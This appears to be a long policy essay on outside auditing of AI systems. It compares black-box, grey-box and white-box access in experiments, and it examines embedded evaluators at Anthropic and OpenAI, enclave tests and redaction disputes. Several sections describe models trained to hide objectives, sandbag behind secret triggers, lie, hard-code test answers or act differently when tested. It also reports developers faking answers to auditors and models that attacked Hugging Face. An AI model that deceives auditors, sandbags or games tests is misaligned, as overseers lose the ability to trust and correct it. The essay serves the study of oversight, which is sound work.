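If the law presumes that an employer's program complies, the auditor must gather enough evidence to reject that presumption, and the employer gains by releasing as little data as possible. If the law presumes a breach, the employer must supply the evidence and so has a reason to open its records. Changing the presumption might therefore increase access without giving the auditor any new power to demand it.

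Cen and Alur wrote that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters can misreport their preferences to an auditor. That claim looks weaker now, because newer language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. A developer can also tamper with answers before the auditor sees them. Cen and Alur left tampering for future work, and Cen later helped study it.

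### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential experiment on access, an "auditing game". They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective searched for it. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an API failed.

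This supports Casper and colleagues, but one failed team is a small sample, and it may have failed for reasons other than access. Access to the weights also came with access to the training data, so the outcome does not show which mattered. A team might find clues to the objective in the training data without looking inside the model.

The study also introduced a technique that does not require access to the model's internals. The tester makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information the model has learned to withhold as an assistant. Ordinary chat services do not offer this option, so what an auditor can do with "black-box" access depends partly on which kinds of query the developer allows.

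### Access, data and compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho published a more systematic comparison in November 2026. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to answer the audit's question. They then varied three resources:

- model access: the probe sees only the model's answer at first, then the score or word probabilities behind it, then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output;
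- data: the number of queries the auditor can make;
- compute: the size of the probe, measured in parameters (its weights).

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | Did the developer pass off the answer to another input as the real one? | Did the language model lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
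| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | From a single query up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the probe's mistakes. If the true gap between two groups is 0.20 and the probe estimates 0.17, the error is 0.03. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

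More access cut the error in estimates of the fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. This fits the Swedish benefits case, in which journalists measured unequal treatment from outcome data without seeing the code.

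The results for manipulated answers were very different. The auditor asks about one input, and a cheating developer returns the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite result. For example, a lender asked about one applicant might send back the model's decision on another. When the probe had only the yes-or-no decision, its score stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05 and the middle layer almost nothing. More queries helped only when the probe had more than the decision, and only up to about 100 per model.

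How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues first simulated a developer who replaced an input with the nearest one that had the opposite result. These substitutes were borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, so an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone. When the researchers matched the substitutes' scores to the originals, access to hidden layers became more valuable. The simulated developer still gave the auditor the genuine internal activity for the substituted input. A real developer might fabricate that too, although faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing one answer.

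For lie detection, the researchers used transcripts in which a system prompt told a language model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive and asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama replied that it was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction. They counted a false reply as a lie only if the model normally answered that question correctly.

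Giving the probe the hidden layer nearest the output raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Seeing the activity of a single layer is only grey-box access under Casper and colleagues' definition, so on this task an auditor could get most of the benefit of looking inside the model without receiving its weights.

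### When data can replace access

Two resources are exchangeable if an auditor can make up for having less of one by using more of the other. The probe for Mistral scored 0.883 with 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities. When it also used one of Mistral's hidden layers, it scored 0.884 with only 180 transcripts. If the company refused access to the hidden layer, an auditor could therefore do about as well by using about 17 times as many transcripts.

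For Qwen, however, no amount of data in the experiment made up for the lack of access to a hidden layer. The probe scored 0.884 with 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities, but 0.983 with one hidden layer and just 100 transcripts. The table gives the average scores for the largest probe.

| Language model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
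|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

More data could make up for less access with Mistral and roughly with Gemma, but not with Llama or Qwen, at least within the range tested. Greater variety might have helped more than greater quantity, since the largest sets of transcripts mostly added more replies about the same statements. A regulator's rule that gave auditors enough access to check Gemma could give them too little to check Qwen, and nobody could tell which case applied without first trying both levels of access.

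An auditor measuring the fairness gap can often use more queries and a better probe instead of deeper access. But when answers are manipulated and the auditor sees only the final decision, neither data nor compute can replace deeper access.

### Lies the probe had not seen before

All these lie-detection scores come from testing each probe on the type of lie it was trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on unfamiliar types, in which a model denies knowing an answer after the user states a harmful purpose, picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question for the same reason, or misdescribes its own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones.

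More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. On the multiple-choice lies, the probe for Llama scored 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers in the study. Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47. More access still helped on other lies, such as Qwen's denials of knowledge, where the score rose from 0.63 with the text alone to 0.87 with full access. More data also had mixed effects. Among probes with full access, the average score on unfamiliar lies fell from about 0.70 with 100 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000.

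The likely reason is overfitting, in which a probe learns details peculiar to its training examples. A probe with access to hidden layers may partly detect the instruction to deceive instead of the lie. An oversight body usually does not know in advance what kind of deception it is looking for, so its own results would probably be closer to the scores on unfamiliar lies.

The finding that compute mattered little for detecting lies is also narrow. It concerns the size of a very small probe, not the resources needed to run a frontier model thousands of times or to read the results, which METR's three researchers ran short of at OpenAI.

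### Better tools and worse investigators

In two other experiments, methods that do not need internal access did better than methods that do. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. A second language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

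The most effective method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Reading the model's internal activity also helped, but less.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison using 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator could chat with the model in every set-up, and in most it also had one other tool.

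The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a helper model to write many fragments of text for the target model to continue, and it needed no access to the target's internals. A tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3 percent. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false reports.

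Internal access helped in some cases. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. One tool, which sorts a model's internal activity into recognisable topics, helped the investigator find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But the investigator found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs by prefilling with a helper model. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the investigator's average success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

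The investigator often had the evidence but failed to use it. It never tried the basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool gave a good clue by pointing to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The investigator's skill was the binding constraint in these runs. That may change as investigators improve, since the one used here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is far from the most capable model available.

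These results are also less favourable to ordinary black-box access than they first appear, because a public chat window does not allow prefilling or text completion. An outside auditor would need the developer's permission to use them. Without that permission, the fair comparison is with the 35.5 percent the investigator achieved by chat alone.

### Five models and 240 hours

Human auditors had similar trouble in an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide what they can do, which could make a dangerous model look safe in a test. One team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, performed badly on certain tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, although two of these behaved oddly in ways that might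 arouse suspicion, such as switching languages.

A second team of three or four people had to identify the two deceptive models. Unlike the teams in the 2025 search for a hidden objective, it could lose by accusing an innocent model. It had the weights of all five models throughout, but the rules limited what it could do with them:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
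| Methods | Reading transcripts, trying prompts, probes of internal activity | The same, plus further training of the models |
| Models judged correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the team suspected all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar was the only one it would deploy. Cedar's bad answers were hard to spot because it had learned to imitate a real, weaker model. Probes of internal activity would have led to somewhat better judgments, but they also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

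Training access was more useful. After training on a single correct example of a test question, Cedar's performance jumped and the team caught it. The team also cleared one harmless model but dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and the team ran out of time before training any model on those. Analysis after the game suggested that with more time the team would probably have caught Oak and cleared another harmless model.

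The team's results therefore improved with access, but too little time and confidence in its tools also limited them. The comparison between the phases is imperfect because the team had already spent 160 hours on the same models before the second phase. Some harmless models also improved after training, so even unlimited time would not have prevented every false accusation.

The institute's real tests are often shorter. It had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, and the published accounts do not mention permission to train the model. If a future model hid its hacking ability as well as Cedar hid its general ability, the institute might not detect it through queries alone.

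### Planted faults and cooperative companies

In these experiments, a researcher can keep the model and the auditor the same, change only the access, and count the correct answers. The records of real audits can't isolate the effect of access this way, because real overseers, such as New York's task force and the state comptroller's staff, differ in more than their access.

Researchers can count correct answers in these experiments only because someone planted the fault, and planted faults may be unusually easy or hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a fault can leave clear traces inside a model, whereas a fault that emerged by itself might be more diffuse. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded much more often on models that readily put their planted bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). Experiments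 on such models will therefore make black-box audits look more effective than they would be on models that rarely state their bias.

The results also depend on the quality of the tools. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes earlier comparisons of white-box probes and black-box monitors as mixed, then reports highly effective probes in a setting where previous researchers had found probes ineffective. A finding that white-box access does not help may mean only that nobody has yet built the right tool, which is a reason for caution about writing today's results into law. The choice of models also limits the evidence. The largest language model that Goyal and colleagues audited had 72 billion parameters, and Sheshadri and colleagues' main results come from a single model with 70 billion, both much less capable than current frontier models.

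The auditors in these experiments got exactly the access that the design promised, with no company negotiating, delaying or withholding anything. Goyal and colleagues' probes also learned from thousands of correctly labelled examples, which an outside auditor would have to produce itself or request from the developer. An auditor can make up for limited access with more data only if it can get that data. A company that refuses to reveal a hidden layer may also limit the number of queries, in which case the auditor of a model like Mistral could not collect the extra 2,820 transcripts it needs.

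## Trials of secure access and embedded evaluators

Except in experiments, the developer usually decides how much access an auditor gets, and it has secrets to protect. In 2026, companies and outside assessors tried several ways of giving more access without revealing those secrets. The most ambitious was the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The evaluators came from nonprofits and private firms, but a government oversight body could use the same methods.

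### Why developers limit access

Developers most fear that someone will steal a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief could train away the model's safeguards, and the developer could never get the stolen copy back. Every outside organisation with a copy is another place to steal it from, and a nonprofit that works with unreleased models is an obvious target. METR, one such nonprofit, reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and had later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

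Partial access can also reveal a lot. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to work out a model's size and internal structure from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator who studies a company's safety filters learns how to get past them, and a dishonest evaluator with access to a model without safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights because people can remember them. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally pass on know-how. A confidentiality agreement forbids this, but a company would struggle to prove where a rival got an idea. Such a leak could also help a less careful developer build a dangerous model sooner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some of the company's safety information could be useful to malicious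 actors, while other details, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive.

Evaluators' access also affects users' privacy. An evaluator needs records of real conversations to find out how a model behaves in everyday use. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and paste confidential contracts into them, and few would expect an outside assessor to read those conversations.

These are good reasons for a developer to stop outsiders from copying its secrets, but weaker reasons to stop them from looking. An evaluator who works on the developer's own machines cannot easily leave with the weights. No technical control can stop evaluators from remembering the know-how they pick up, but they can at least limit how many people learn each secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know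 about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

### Looking without copying

| Arrangement | How it works | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface | The evaluator sends requests to a model on the developer's servers | The weights | The evaluator's questions, which the developer can record |
| On-site reading room | The evaluator reads files on the developer's premises, sometimes with an escort | The files, from copying | Whatever the evaluator remembers |
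| Secure enclave | A sealed part of a computer runs the evaluator's test on the developer's model | The weights and the test questions | Whatever the results reveal |

According to Charnock and colleagues, a controlled interface can let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools without receiving the model's weights. The developer can also limit each account to the material an evaluator needs, record what the evaluator opens and make the account expire on a set date.

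Those records are a problem if the test has to stay secret. The European Commission can order a developer to turn off its logging, but then has to trust that the developer has done so. A secure enclave is meant to remove the need for that trust.

Suppose that the UK AI Security Institute has 500 secret questions about hacking and wants to put them to an unreleased model. A test in an enclave could run like this:

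1. The institute and the developer agree on a program that will ask the questions, mark the answers and release only the total score. Both sides read its code.
2. The computer chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program it approved.
3. The developer encrypts the model's weights and the institute encrypts its questions, in such a way that only this enclave can unlock them.
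4. The program unlocks both inside the enclave, runs the test and marks the answers.
5. Both sides receive the score, say 412 out of 500, and the enclave erases everything else.

The institute tests the model without showing the developer its questions or seeing the model's weights. This would suit the American government's hacking tests, whose contents are classified. But the institute doesn't see the model's answers either. A model that refused every question would score zero, the same as one that knew nothing about hacking. The program could count refusals separately, but only if someone had set it up to do so beforehand.

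The two sides also have to limit the number of runs. Otherwise, the institute could submit the questions one at a time and learn which ones the model got right. The enclave also does not show that the tested model is the one the developer later releases. Someone would have to compare the two models' fingerprints to check that.

Enclaves are also awkward to use. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Trask and colleagues in which all parties still had to be online at the same time. They think such privacy tools probably need to handle very large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves suit repeated, fixed tests better than investigations, where each question depends on earlier findings. METR's researchers at OpenAI, for example, could not have specified in advance what they would need to look for.

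### How much access, and for how long

Charnock and colleagues match their three levels of access to the phrases that the EU's code of practice uses for "appropriate" access:

| Phrase in the code | Proposed access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| "best practice" | Black-box, with minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| "the state of the art" | Grey-box, with substantial information | A model much more capable than the last |
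| "more innovative" | White-box, with comprehensive information | A leap in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels of information are clearest in what a company reveals about its own tests. At the lowest level, it may confirm only that its results do not contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR. At the middle level, it describes its methods and margins of error. At the highest, it shares full reports and transcripts, so the evaluator can check whether the company tested the model properly.

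The length of access matters as much as its depth. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually have no time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed. But over a longer period, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluator has tested a different version from the one the public gets.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how confident a reader can be in the conclusions. The lowest level describes the best of current practice in AI, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The second level, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's own statements. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Brundage and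 colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce of experts from AI laboratories, evaluators and the security field. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* classifies threats and provides an "Access–Risk Matrix" for judging the security risks of outside access. It recommends shared definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, common security controls, and regular reviews as threats change. It also says that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluations.

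One of RUSI's principles is "least privilege", which means giving people only the access their task requires. This works well for an agreed test but less well for someone looking for unknown problems, who cannot say which files they need before reading them.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

The case for embedding evaluators inside AI companies became much stronger after models still in development attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught such an incident. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming, hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest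 in this conclusion. The argument is still sound, because an evaluator who receives a finished model a week before launch cannot examine what earlier versions did.

In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. A letter backed by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for both companies to meet, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

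On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they have company equipment and a place to work in its offices. They can use the tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

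This is a large change from METR's earlier work. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's own assessment of sabotage risks, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. An evaluator with that kind of access depends heavily on the company's choice of documents and on its answers, as the Australian ombudsman did in the Robodebt case. An evaluator who can search internal systems is more likely to notice that something is missing.

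Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

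### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside assessors, each with its own subject and limits. The table compares their arrangements with METR's at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Evaluator | Time and staff | What it can see | What the company can keep out of its reports |
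|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October | Most of what Anthropic's own risk team can use | Sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff | Confidential information, and some of what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Confidential information |
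| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The internal activity of models | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. Under further terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI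 had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Apollo has an unusual rule about what OpenAI employees tell its evaluators. If an engineer says that the team skipped a safety test, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over its employees' testimony. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits in public as an essential part of the pilot.

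Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

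The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model during this pilot, it could not tell the public, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is to receive an unredacted version of the findings.

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors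 can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Von Arx's objection about Slack is strong. In the Robodebt inquiry, officials' emails to one another showed what their formal letters had left out. But messages between colleagues also contain trade secrets and private remarks, so a company might reasonably prefer to let evaluators search them for an agreed purpose rather than open everything.

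### The fight over what evaluators can publish

The companies made public promises before they had agreed on terms. In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had sought significant control over publication and feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The companies and evaluators had discussed having employees watch the teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

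In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, according to the sources, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

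Anthropic's announcement about METR two days later was consistent with its reply. But a company that cannot veto a report can still remove much of it. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said that it had been free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

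This is a reasonable aim, because if AI is helping a company build better models much faster, the details that show the danger may also show competitors how to do the same. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the laboratories similarly told Reuters that important trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This helps readers know how much they are taking on trust, but it does not let them check the conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have disagreed.

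A report that is redacted for the public can still be shown to the government in full. An oversight body with secure premises and a duty of confidentiality could compare the two versions and judge whether the cuts were necessary. None of the announced terms gives a government body that role.

### What a pilot can show

In an early trial in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a colleague from Redwood Research, had also found new weaknesses. A company can therefore learn something useful by letting outsiders examine some of its most sensitive defences. Nothing in METR's list of publications suggests that either visit led to a leak.

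A pilot shows only that a method worked once, with a company that had agreed to it. The company approves the subject of the evaluation and often the evaluators, and it knows when they are coming. The pilot doesn't show how the company would behave if it had something damaging to hide, or if a launch worth billions depended on the result. Similarly, a successful enclave test on a small model wouldn't establish that the method works on a frontier model, which needs far more computing power.

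Pilots can also hide refusals. METR ran an earlier pilot with several developers, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. But it had also offered a "silent exit option" that would let a company withdraw without publicity. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced this design. It also said that companies had removed some interesting supporting details, and that it had not mentioned every cut because it judged them unimportant to its conclusions.

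Transluce's promise to list OpenAI's refusals is a useful precedent. Such lists from several pilots would show what companies consistently withhold, which the secret agreements with the British and American testing bodies do not reveal.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Amodei's September essay compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees, and Anthropic's October announcement likened METR's team to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their daily work quite well, since both groups work inside the company, see confidential records and follow decisions as the company makes them.

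Bank examiners have legal powers that METR does not. An American national bank must admit examiners from its federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The law lets them examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, the regulator can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. METR, by contrast, can ask Anthropic for a document and complain publicly if it doesn't get one.

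Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and doubts its independence, quoting METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but those terms do not resolve the objection about authority. Gyges's harshest claim, that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, is harder to accept after METR's November report, in which METR openly stated how much Anthropic had cut.

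The funding also differs. The Comptroller's office charges national banks fees to pay for their supervision, and a bank that dislikes a report cannot stop paying. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

METR's report is public, whereas examination reports on individual banks are normally confidential. The public accepts that confidentiality partly because the regulator receives the full report and can act on it. No regulator has that role for METR's report, which makes the public version valuable and Anthropic's redactions more damaging than they would be in banking.

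### What a government body could take over

As a first step toward giving existing evaluators a firmer position, a government could charge every frontier developer a fee and pay the evaluators from a common fund. A company could then no longer cut off an evaluator's income by ending the relationship. The fund could also pay for inspections at companies that have not volunteered for any.

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's board committee. A public body could also take on this role, hearing both sides in private and deciding. Its staff would need to be able to tell a real trade secret from an embarrassing fact, which is difficult without recent experience of frontier research.

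Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation for poor work. They also suggest that regulators should sometimes receive full, unredacted audit reports. A regulator that received reports from several companies could notice a problem common to all the companies, even if each one barred its evaluators from working for a rival.

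Governments could also place their own staff inside the companies, as Hungary has proposed for the EU, but they would have to compete for the same few experts. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, while the American testing centre receives $10 million a year. With a budget that small, supervising private evaluators may be more realistic for the centre than doing all the evaluations itself.

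The European Commission already has the legal power to make such an arrangement compulsory and to appoint outside experts for it. METR, Apollo and Transluce would be natural choices, but the Commission must consider an expert's recent contracts with AI developers. The agreements that gave these evaluators their experience inside the companies could therefore count against them.

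## Cases where skill, authority or independence was the limit

An oversight body can have information and still fail to use it, as New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection appears to have done with hiring software. Employers must post some of the evidence on their websites, so the department had easier access than embedded evaluators, who have to negotiate over nearly everything they see. State auditors who read the same documents found at least 17 possible breaches where the department had found one.

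### One possible breach or seventeen

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that screens job applicants or employees up for promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

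The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a program passes 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.72 still complies if it carries out the audit, posts the summary and notifies candidates.

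In December 2025 the state comptroller's office published an audit of how the department had enforced the law over its first two years. According to Timko and Schmidt's detailed account, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department had reviewed 32 companies whose bias audits were already public and which Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had named in their publications. The department therefore did not have to find the companies itself or struggle to get the documents.

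According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in the 32 bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. The possible breaches concerned the audits' quality, data and methods, the independence of the people who did them, and how employers had posted them.

The auditors also found that the department decided whether companies had broken the law without using its formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews or consulting the city's technology office, which was available to it. Its weakness was therefore partly organisational, since the city had more expertise than the reviewers used. The department cited limited resources, which may explain why it relied mainly on complaints, but is a weaker explanation for why it missed so much in 32 documents it had chosen to review.

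Few real cases come this close to an experiment in which two auditors have the same access but differ in skill and method. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has confirmed the 17 possible breaches, and state auditors checking on a regulator have a reason to look for mistakes. But even if half of the 17 turned out to be harmless, the department would have missed seven or eight.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division. If the department's reviews of hiring software improve without any new right to information, that would strengthen the case that people and methods were the problem.

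### What the testing bodies could do with more access

The bodies that test frontier models also have very different budgets. The US testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK AI Security Institute. The gap is set to widen, as HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. Even spread over five years, that is £24 million a year, more than double the American centre's budget. The institute also reports more than £15 million in research grants, which is also more than the American centre receives in a year.

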